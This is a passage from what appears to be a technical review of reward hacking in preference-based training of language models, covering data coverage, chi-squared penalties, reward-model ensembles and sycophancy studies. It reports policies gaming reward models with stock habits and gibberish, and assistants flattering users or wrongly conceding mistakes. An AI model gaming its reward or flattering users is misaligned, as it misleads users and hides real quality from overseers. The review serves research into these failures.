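For Type II hacking, Rashidinejad and Tian reverse the values, so A and B are worth 0 and C is worth 1. The initial model is already the best under the cap and gives C 57.6% of the time. C again appears in about one comparison, with at least a 10% chance that it appears exactly once and loses. DPO then lowers C's probability to a third, and the average true value falls from 0.576 to 0.333. DPO's built-in KL penalty does not prevent this at any weight.

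In principle, Type II hacking could make a model sycophantic. Suppose the model originally warned the restaurant investor about her lease, and the data contains only one comparison of such a warning with a compliment. If the compliment happened to win, training would suppress the warning.

But chance is a poor explanation for sycophancy in general. Candid answers will lose by luck on some prompts and win by luck on others, and a neural network that scores features shared by many prompts averages over both. Across several companies' datasets, luck would make some models too flattering and others too blunt. Cheng and colleagues instead found excess affirmation across 11 leading models, which chance is unlikely to explain. If thin data does cause sycophancy, something must bias the errors toward flattery.

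### Measuring coverage

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a coverage coefficient to measure how well the data covers a policy. It assumes that the answers in the data come from the reference policy.

C = average, over the policy's answers, of (policy's probability of the answer / reference policy's probability of it)

The reference policy has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time has a coefficient of 1/0.01, or 100. The coefficient equals one plus the chi-squared divergence from the previous section.

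The coefficient matters because it limits how much worse the reward model can be on the new policy's answers than on its own data. Take the error in the score difference between two answers, one from the new policy and one from the reference policy. Then

average error for the new policy ≤ √C × (root-mean-square error on the data)

If the error on the data is 0.02, the average error for a policy with a coefficient of 100 is at most 0.2. For a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million answer, the coefficient is a million and the limit rises to 20. That limit is useless if true rewards run from 0 to 1.

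KL divergence grows much more slowly because it averages the logarithm of the same ratio. It is 4.6 for the policy that always gives the 1% answer and 13.8 for the one that always gives the one-in-a-million answer, so it triples while the coefficient rises by a factor of 10,000.

A policy can also have poor coverage despite a tiny KL divergence. Suppose it gives the one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is 0.08, but its coefficient is about 101, slightly higher than that of the policy with a KL divergence of 4.6. A KL limit of 0.1 would allow this policy.

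### Pessimism

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning already had a remedy for poor coverage, called pessimism in the face of uncertainty. It means judging each policy by the lowest estimate of its reward that the data supports. In practice, a developer subtracts a penalty from the policy's estimated reward, with a larger penalty where the data is thinner.

Huang and colleagues prove that a chi-squared penalty works in this way. If n is the number of comparisons, the trained policy falls short of any policy you choose to compare it with by at most

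constant × √(C × log(number of candidate policies) / n)

where C is the coefficient of the comparison policy, provided the developer sets the penalty's weight well. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data covers well. Without pessimism, guarantees typically depend on the largest coefficient among all the candidate policies, so a single badly covered candidate can ruin them.

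The formula shows how the amount of data needed grows as coverage gets worse, but a developer could not use it to set a labelling budget because of its constant. The constant includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of true rewards. This factor is about 7 if R is 1 and about 22,000 if R is 5. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model. When one answer is much better than another, people almost always choose the better one, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from their choices.

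Huang and colleagues build the penalty into DPO by changing one line of it, and call the result chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). The change limits how much training can raise an answer's probability. With a KL penalty of weight τ, training can multiply that probability by up to exp(R/τ). Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same weight lowers the limit to about 1 + R/τ. If R is 1 and τ is 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

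They illustrate the difference with an example in which the reference policy can give four answers. It gives an ordinary answer, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless answer almost all the rest of the time. The other two answers are rare. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and each appears once on average in a dataset of n comparisons, which contains 2n answers. If n is 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears. The developer then can't tell from the data which of the two is good, and the reward model may score the worthless one higher.

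The table gives the results for that case, calculated from the formulas for the two penalties. The reference policy has an average true value of 0.25.

| Weight τ | KL only: bad rare answer | KL only: true value | With chi-squared: bad rare answer | With chi-squared: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
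| 0.02 | 100% | 0.00 | 1.2% | 0.49 |

A KL penalty works fairly well here if its weight is high enough, but the policy collapses onto the bad answer once the weight drops below some value between 0.1 and 0.05. With the chi-squared term, the policy stays close to the ordinary answer at all the lower weights. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder example in which DPO fails at every weight.

They ask whether overoptimisation happens because the data lacks the necessary information or because training makes poor use of it. Both happen in this example. No method could have found the good rare answer from data that never included it. But the data was enough to identify the ordinary answer as a safe choice, and DPO still moved away from it at low weights.

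The example also reproduces an effect that several researchers have seen in DPO, where training can make both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data less probable. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the ordinary answer falls from 50% to 4% even though it usually won its comparisons. The common worthless answer nearly disappears, and the probability that both answers lose goes to an answer that nobody compared.

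Extrapolation isn't always harmful. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the data omits the best of three answers, but DPO can still promote it. The features of the middle answer lie halfway between those of the other two, so a model that scores features linearly can infer the missing score from the comparisons it has. The leaflet summariser extrapolated in the same way, but the trend in its data did not continue.

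Huang and colleagues tested χPO on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Weight τ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At its best setting, χPO does not outperform DPO by more than the margin of error, but it does far less damage when a developer trains for too long or sets the penalty too low. This is partly because the same weight produces a stricter penalty in χPO, so the rows compare penalties of different strengths.

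The guarantee for χPO also requires every rater's choices to follow from a single underlying score. Real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual goal is then a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is not enough to find it, however many comparisons the developer has. The developer also needs data about the other policies to know that none of them beats it.

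### When the comparisons come from another model

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that χPO can also suffer Type I hacking, which seems to contradict the guarantee. Their proof uses the second version of the three-answer example, where A and B are worth 1 and C is worth 0. If the penalty's weight is at most 1/3, one lucky win for C leads χPO to make all three answers equally probable, as DPO does.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about where the data came from. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference policy wrote the answers, so an answer it often gives will appear often in the data. In the three-answer example, the initial model gives C 16% of the time, but C appears in only one comparison. The policy that gives all three answers equally often has a coverage coefficient of 1.24 when measured against the initial model, but over 220 when measured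 against each answer's share of a 1,000-comparison dataset. A chi-squared penalty measured from the initial model is therefore small for a policy that the data covers very poorly.

Rashidinejad and Tian call Huang and colleagues' assumption restrictive because developers often reuse preference datasets collected from other models. In the 2024 version of their paper, they concluded that staying close to the initial model is not pessimistic enough, and they included χPO in that criticism. In the published version, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) limit the claim to KL divergence, but their theorem still covers χPO. The criticism seems right for reused data. A penalty can reflect uncertainty only if it measures distance from the answers that people compared, and the initial model's answers may differ from those.

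Their own method, POWER, trains the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons fairly well. It also raises the probability of the preferred answers in the data. Its guarantee depends on what the data cover, regardless of which model wrote the answers. In the first version of the three-answer example, POWER finds the best policy under the cap.

POWER does not solve Type II hacking. It still loses more than 0.2 in that example, because a pessimistic method also underrates a good answer whose only recorded comparison is a loss. To address this, Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels, which gradually adjust the recorded preferences for rarely compared pairs during training until those pairs no longer change the model. Frequently compared pairs keep their influence. This helps if the initial model was right about the rare answers, but it also preserves any mistakes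 the model made about them.

They tested the combined method, POWER-DL, on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. They measured the models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusting for response length.

| Data | DPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset, about 7,000 comparisons | 18.5% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Existing dataset, about 61,000 comparisons | 22.5% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
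| Initial model's own answers, smaller prompt set | 40.9% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Initial model's own answers, larger prompt set | 44.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL's gain over DPO is largest with the smallest dataset, as expected if DPO's main weakness were chance errors in thin data. But the existing datasets also differ in content, and training on them started from different initial models. Dividing by the length of each answer may also explain some of the gain, since both POWER and SimPO do this, and SimPO also beat DPO on both existing datasets. POWER-DL does improve on DPO on this benchmark, but the results don't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from chance errors.

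### Does generating new answers relax the requirement?

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that existing methods need data spread over every possible prompt and answer to be sure of reaching the best policy. No dataset comes close to this, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. For developers with a fixed dataset, they recommend pessimism, which means lowering reward estimates where they are uncertain. For developers who can collect more data, they recommend repeatedly gathering feedback on new answers chosen to reduce uncertainty.

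Generating new answers may help even if nobody labels them. Standard RLHF is online, meaning it trains on answers the current policy generates, whereas DPO is offline. Song and colleagues prove that the two methods need different kinds of coverage. They define coverage by the largest ratio between the probability a policy assigns to an answer and the probability the reference policy assigns to it.

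Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some limit for every possible policy. Since one of those policies always gives the rarest answer, the reference policy must give every answer at least some minimum probability. Local coverage means that the ratio stays below a limit for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues show that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee good performance, while local coverage is enough for online RLHF.

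One example of DPO's failure has three possible answers, and the reference policy never gives the third. DPO implicitly scores an answer as τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. If τ is 0.1 and DPO understates the scores of the first two answers by 0.01, each is about 9.5% less probable than it should be. Probabilities must sum to one, so the trained policy gives the third answer about 9.5% of the time, although there is no evidence about that answer.

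Since the reference policy never gives the third answer, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective (reward minus penalty) is minus infinity. This is less worrying in practice because real language models give every answer some probability. If the reference policy gave the third answer once in a million times, the probability that the trained policy puts on that answer would add only about 1 to the KL divergence. But the trained policy would still give an untested answer 9.5% of the time.

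An online method can detect the leak because it calculates the KL penalty on answers the current policy has just written. An offline method checks only the answers in the dataset, which doesn't include the third answer. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most 2R/τ, so local coverage within that distance is enough.

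That distance can be very large. If R is 1 and τ is 0.1, the limit is 20, which allows a policy to always give an answer that the reference policy gives once in 485 million times. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially, and assume it stays reasonably small. They also suspect that a KL penalty is too weak to guarantee that RLHF matches the best well-covered policy, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' criticism.

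The hybrid method HyPO trains on the same old comparisons as DPO but adds a KL penalty calculated on new, unlabelled answers. On the summarisation task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter chat model, DPO lowered the average score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. Because both methods used the same comparisons, some of the damage from DPO came from how it used the data.

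### Do online and offline training have the same optima?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, contains a proof that seems to rule out any such advantage. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and a policy cannot add information by generating more answers. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scores, and training finds the exact optimum, then online and offline methods have the same best solutions, whatever the data covers.

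This does not contradict the result of Song and colleagues, because they assume a limit on the scores of their online method's reward model, which developers often enforce by clipping or rescaling. They assume no limit on the scores implicit in DPO, arguing that there is no natural way to impose one. The limit adds information about the true reward and rules out the extreme policies that cause DPO to fail. The equivalence proof gives both methods the same set of scores, so neither has this advantage.

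The anonymous paper's experiments show a gap that its theory does not predict. Every version used the same summarisation task, human comparisons, starting model and DPO loss. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with summaries written by people.

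| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training steps do not explain the difference. Online DPO from the starting model took as many steps as offline DPO, and a second pass of offline DPO raised the smaller model only to 52.2%. The paper also reports evidence against a better KL penalty as the sole explanation, though it does not rule out that the penalty contributes.

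They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a good judging rule from relatively few comparisons, and online training considers only policies that are best under some such rule. Offline DPO has to find a good policy directly, among many more possibilities. If they are right, whether a dataset is too thin depends partly on the training method, because the same comparisons could be enough to train a reward model but too few to train a good policy with offline DPO.

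## Which features do optimised models exploit, and does more data remove them?

When an optimised model repeats the same padding, layout or opening across many prompts, the reward model is probably rewarding a feature that merely accompanied good answers in its training data. Chance errors alone would not explain the repetition.

Suppose that the raters of leaflet summaries care only about how many warnings a summary includes, and that each warning takes up one line. A reward model might compute

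score = a × warnings + b × lines

If warnings and lines rise by the same amount in every comparison, the data determines only the sum a + b. A reward model with a = 1 and b = 0 predicts the same choices as one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and the two differ only on summaries that nobody compared. Under the second model, a policy can gain 20 points by adding 40 lines of repetition, as much as it would gain from 20 new warnings, each on its own line.

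Real data would include a few summaries that are long but incomplete, but a test on held-out pairs might still not reveal that a reward model relies on length. Suppose the longer summary has more warnings in 95% of pairs, and raters choose the one with more warnings 80% of the time. A reward model that counts warnings predicts 80% of choices correctly, and one that counts only lines predicts 77%. With 500 test pairs, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, which is larger than the difference between the two models. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so length accompanies quality in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between accuracy on such data and accuracy on the optimised policy's answers. To measure that gap, developers need labels for the optimised answers.

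### Accurate reward models, failed robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure in simulated robots. The tasks were reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A known true reward decided every comparison, so rater bias played no part. For each task, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, then trained one policy on its scores and another on the true reward.

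| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models scored the failed policies higher than the successful ones, so the error was in the scores, not the optimiser.

In the feeding data, most runs brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, but this distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the head. In the reaching data, fast joint movement correlated slightly with high reward, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun.

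The datasets were probably less varied than their size suggests. Pairing each of 324 runs with every other gives exactly 52,326 comparisons, so each dataset may have contained only a few hundred runs. More comparisons among the same runs can't show what is wrong with putting a spoon behind someone's head.

Tien and colleagues greatly improved performance on the reaching task by deleting inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds. This did not help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. For scratching, neither more comparisons nor a larger network was enough, but performance improved sharply once they added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. In a further experiment, a penalty for leaving the training data made performance worse.

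Label errors harmed the policies much more than they reduced test accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5% that were trained on less data. Reward models trained on noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those trained on clean labels when measured on the training data, but further from it when measured on what the trained robots did.

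A reward model can also fail because it lacks information that the judgements depend on. When the feeding reward model had no information about the food, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. Something similar could happen with a chat assistant if raters look up a fact before choosing, because the reward model receives only the text of the two answers.

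These reward models were small networks with no prior knowledge. A language model trained on descriptions of people eating might not make this mistake, so the experiment is better evidence of how such failures arise than of how common they are in chat assistants.

### Why several reward models make the same mistake

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. Suppose five reward models all overrate long answers by 2 points because longer answers tended to be better in their shared data, and each also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging the scores reduces that standard deviation to about 0.45 points but doesn't reduce the 2-point overrating. Taking the lowest score removes about 1.2 points on average, so the ensemble still overrates long answers by about 0.8 points.

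Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models for language models share some errors but not others. Optimising for one reward model did not improve the score from another trained on the same data, so part of the error differed between them. Ensembles of reward models reduced this overoptimisation. They worked better when the members had separate pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

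When reward models disagree about an answer, the preference data probably doesn't determine its score. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a shared error can come from a coincidence in the data or from raters who really do prefer longer answers. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later ensembles that save computation by sharing a network among the members, or that average the parameters of several reward models. Neither method adds comparisons in which the better answer isn't the longer one.

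Correcting for a single known feature has also had limited success. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that too much optimisation also harms models trained with DPO and similar methods. Smaller models, and models that stayed closer to the reference policy, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. A length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but did not relieve the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

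### Nonsense that outscores good answers

Length and layout at least look like signs of quality to a human reader. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that reward models can also give very high scores to text that no reader would take for an answer. The main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. This model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. An automated search found nonsense texts that averaged 33.6 in one version of the experiment and 43.8 in another. In the second version, all 800 texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

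Random strings, by contrast, averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answer. So unfamiliar text does not usually score high, and a developer who tested the reward model on random strings would find nothing wrong. Raters would reject the high-scoring nonsense at once, so the error comes from a gap in the preference data. But labelling more random strings would hardly help, because the reward model already gives them low scores.

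The search used no KL penalty. A penalty would probably keep a policy away from most such texts, as with the high-scoring strings Kwa and colleagues found, because the reference policy almost never produces them. The experiment gives more reason to distrust benchmark rankings of reward models than to expect a chat assistant to write such texts.

### Does a larger dataset help?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study from OpenAI that introduced gold reward models, remains the starting point for work on this question. A gold model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the experimenters trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

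best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and reaches α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the best score and how far a policy can move before its gold score falls. The experimenters chose the best-of-N formula from runs with N up to 1,000 and tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, and larger policies did not overoptimise more.

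If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would not have fallen as the proxy rose. If that noise were as variable as the gold score, the gold score would have risen by half a point for each extra point of proxy. The experimenters therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality. But the heavy-tailed errors and unlucky comparisons of rare answers described in the previous sections could also produce a fall.

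More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all improved beyond that point. Four passes through the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas four times as much data helped substantially. Zhang and colleagues miscite the study as finding that overoptimisation worsens with more training data. The study did not find a clean formula for the effect of data size, and Aouad and colleagues try to supply one with their joint law.

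The study also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. This seems to conflict with the robot experiments, where validation accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the policy performed. Both findings could be right if held-out tests can separate bad reward models from decent ones but cannot rank the decent ones.

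*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the gold-model design with best-of-N sampling, on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Hacking was more apparent when the proxy had less training data or when the labels contained errors. In some cases, true reward fell from the start of selection.

The amount of data used to train the policy also matters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the reward came from an AI judge rather than human preference data. When the experimenters trained the policy on only a random 20% of the data, training reward rose faster but validation accuracy was worse. They warn that a hack learned on a few prompts may spread to many others. Adding human comparisons would not remove that risk if the policy were still trained on a narrow set of prompts.

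### Comparing the new policy's answers

The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* calls the mismatch between old comparisons and the current policy's answers a major bottleneck. One remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers (on-policy data) and periodically retrain the reward model.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning predicts how much this gains, on the assumption that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by

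β × d × log k

The second round adds 0.69βd, the third another 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the procedure with a gold model and found similarly diminishing returns. Overoptimisation shrank each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

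*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) ran DPO in rounds and found that improving the responses in the dataset between rounds led to higher win rates on unfamiliar data than reusing the same responses. But the main runs showed no consistent sign of reward hacking, so the comparison is evidence about quality in general.

The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues is a cheaper substitute for on-policy data. It gives each old comparison a weight of

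(current probability of answer 1 × current probability of answer 2) / (original probability of answer 1 × original probability of answer 2)

They trained the policy, reweighted the comparisons, retrained the reward model, and continued from there. The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold model scored above a reference answer.

| Model and task | Standard RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
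|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat, and only the first row averages over several runs. Part of the gain may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. The method re-centres the penalty on the latest policy at each stage, which lets the policy move further than standard training does. Exact weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate the rest, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising the ratios to the power of 0.001. If the current policy is a million times as likely as the original to write a pair of answers, that pair counts at most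 1.4% more than one whose probability has not changed.

### Retraining a reward model on its known faults

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested whether data about known exploits stops further hacking. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to reply to patients in counselling conversations and to write short stories. The counselling reward model learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations, and the story reward model from people's choices between stories.

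Outside benchmarks served as proxies for true quality. For counselling, a language model played the patient over ten turns and a language-model judge rated the conversation from 1 to 6. Another benchmark rated the stories from 0 to 100.

| Task | Reward used | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
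| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When the reward model supplied the only reward, its score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Almost all the stories ended up containing "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the reasoning that the model wrote before each story, which the reward model never scored. The share of this reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. In counselling, the rating for natural, unformulaic language fell most, from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 late in training.

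The evolving penalties in the table change the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for bad habits in the high-scoring ones, and can add one penalty to a list. A second language model checks every new answer against the list and deducts half a point for each habit it finds. A penalty leaves the list once sampled answers no longer trigger it.

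The penalties slowed the decline and raised the peak in both tasks. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges found the same advantage in the counselling conversations. The method can only penalise habits after they appear, and "Okay" spread as it had before until a penalty explicitly covered it.

Baldo and colleagues then used the counselling penalties to build about 15,000 new training pairs, which they added to the original 30,000. Each new pair contained two answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model, while the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty.

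The retrained reward model was 78.61% accurate on test pairs, compared with 78.48% before retraining. Optimising against it produced the same rise and fall in the benchmark score. A new run with penalties revealed 15 bad habits, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the 20 found with the original reward model.

The nearly unchanged accuracy is weak evidence about whether the new pairs worked, because the habits in question may rarely determine which reply is better in ordinary test pairs. The two lists of habits are better evidence. Both include asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words before a question, and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion at length, so retraining did not remove every old exploit. One new habit is excessive brevity, such as the one-word reply "Night." Most of the original penalties are for wordiness, so the preferred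 answer in the added pairs probably tended to be the shorter one. The new reward model may have extrapolated that trend too far.

This was a limited test of what better data can do. No psychologist judged the added pairs, and a language model decided which answers had a listed fault. Every preferred answer had to score well under the old reward model, so any fault not yet listed could enter the new data as a mark of a good answer. Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once, in one domain.

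Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, had more success with a smaller addition. They used the reward model's own scores to find answers it misjudged, then added corrected pairs that enlarged the training data by about 10%. They tested the retrained models by padding answers, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. The models were more robust on average, although capitals were a slight exception. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 0.6 points on one dataset and 1.7 on the other, within the margin of error for 512 test pairs.

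A fixed set of alterations is a less demanding test of a reward model than optimisation, which moves the policy towards whatever the reward model still overrates. Pathmanathan and Huang also trained policies on the new scores and got equal or slightly better results, but they optimised fairly lightly, using best-of-16 sampling, DPO, and reinforcement learning with early stopping. They do not claim that the method protects against every kind of rephrasing.

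### Do new exploits count against the data explanation?

Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other ways to exploit a reward model after developers correct specific biases. This is also what we would expect if gaps in the data cause the problem. Fluri and colleagues' argument implies that correcting a few harmful styles leaves many others, and adding 15,000 pairs aimed at 20 habits corrects only a few. New exploits therefore don't refute the data-gap explanation, but they make it less likely that listing the faults of one training run and adding data about them will be enough.

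But if the explanation predicts new exploits whatever data developers add, finding them isn't evidence for it either. A better test is how far developers can optimise a model before its quality falls. If gaps in the preference data are the cause, each round of accurate labels on the model's latest answers should delay the fall and raise peak quality. The experiments with gold models support this for the first few rounds. They also suggest that some overoptimisation persists even when the labels match the true reward by construction, at least with the amounts of data tried so far.

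Even this test could mislead if the psychologists judged one reply at a time. Baldo and colleagues point out that a single "Okay" is harmless and becomes a fault only when most replies begin with it. A person comparing two replies to one patient cannot see this repetition, however many pairs they judge. In a separate run, the policy continued its own conversations for up to four replies, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. A reward model could learn that repetition is a fault if raters compared whole conversations, or sets of answers to different prompts.

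## Does sycophancy come from missing data or from what raters prefer?

To separate these two causes, researchers can show raters a sycophantic answer next to an honest one and see which they choose.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first close study of the question in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They then looked for the cause in the preference data.

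### What predicted a rater's choice

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more assertive, or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then estimated an effect for each feature:

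P(rater prefers A) = logistic(sum of effect × feature)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score that depends only on named features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No feature had a large effect alone. If two answers differed in only one feature, raters would choose the one with the favoured feature at most about 56% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although assertiveness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

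This is evidence that raters like agreement, but it doesn't show that they like agreement with mistakes. The feature combines beliefs with preferences, so a vegetarian recipe counts as matching the views of a user who asked for one. The analysis also doesn't separate true beliefs from false ones.

### When raters see a mistake and its correction

Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more direct test from 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that humans use only 10% of their brains. They paired a sycophantic answer that supported the misconception with either a bare correction or a correction that explained the mistake. To make the sycophantic answer convincing, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

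The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the group of misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure exaggerates the problem, because the sycophantic answer contained an argument and the bare correction did not. A reward model that gives higher scores to explanations would produce the same result. Anthropic had also trained this reward model partly on AI judgements about harmlessness, so its scores do not reflect human raters alone.

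The researchers also asked five crowdworkers to compare each explained correction with its paired sycophantic answer. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. More votes would therefore help a reward model learn to correct easy mistakes, but might not help with hard ones. The crowdworkers had no internet access and were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so some of them may have been fooled by persuasive wrong answers even if they had no preference for flattery.

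In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. Its pick was sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. For about 25% of them, every answer was sycophantic, so even an ideal judge that always prefers the truth would have picked a sycophantic one. A truthful answer was available for the other 75%, but the reward model picked a sycophantic answer instead in about two-thirds of these cases.

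However, optimisation did not always make ordinary models more sycophantic. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model, using up to 32 answers, made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But repeating the poem mistake became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, as did giving warmer feedback on work the user liked.

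### When does optimisation increase agreement?

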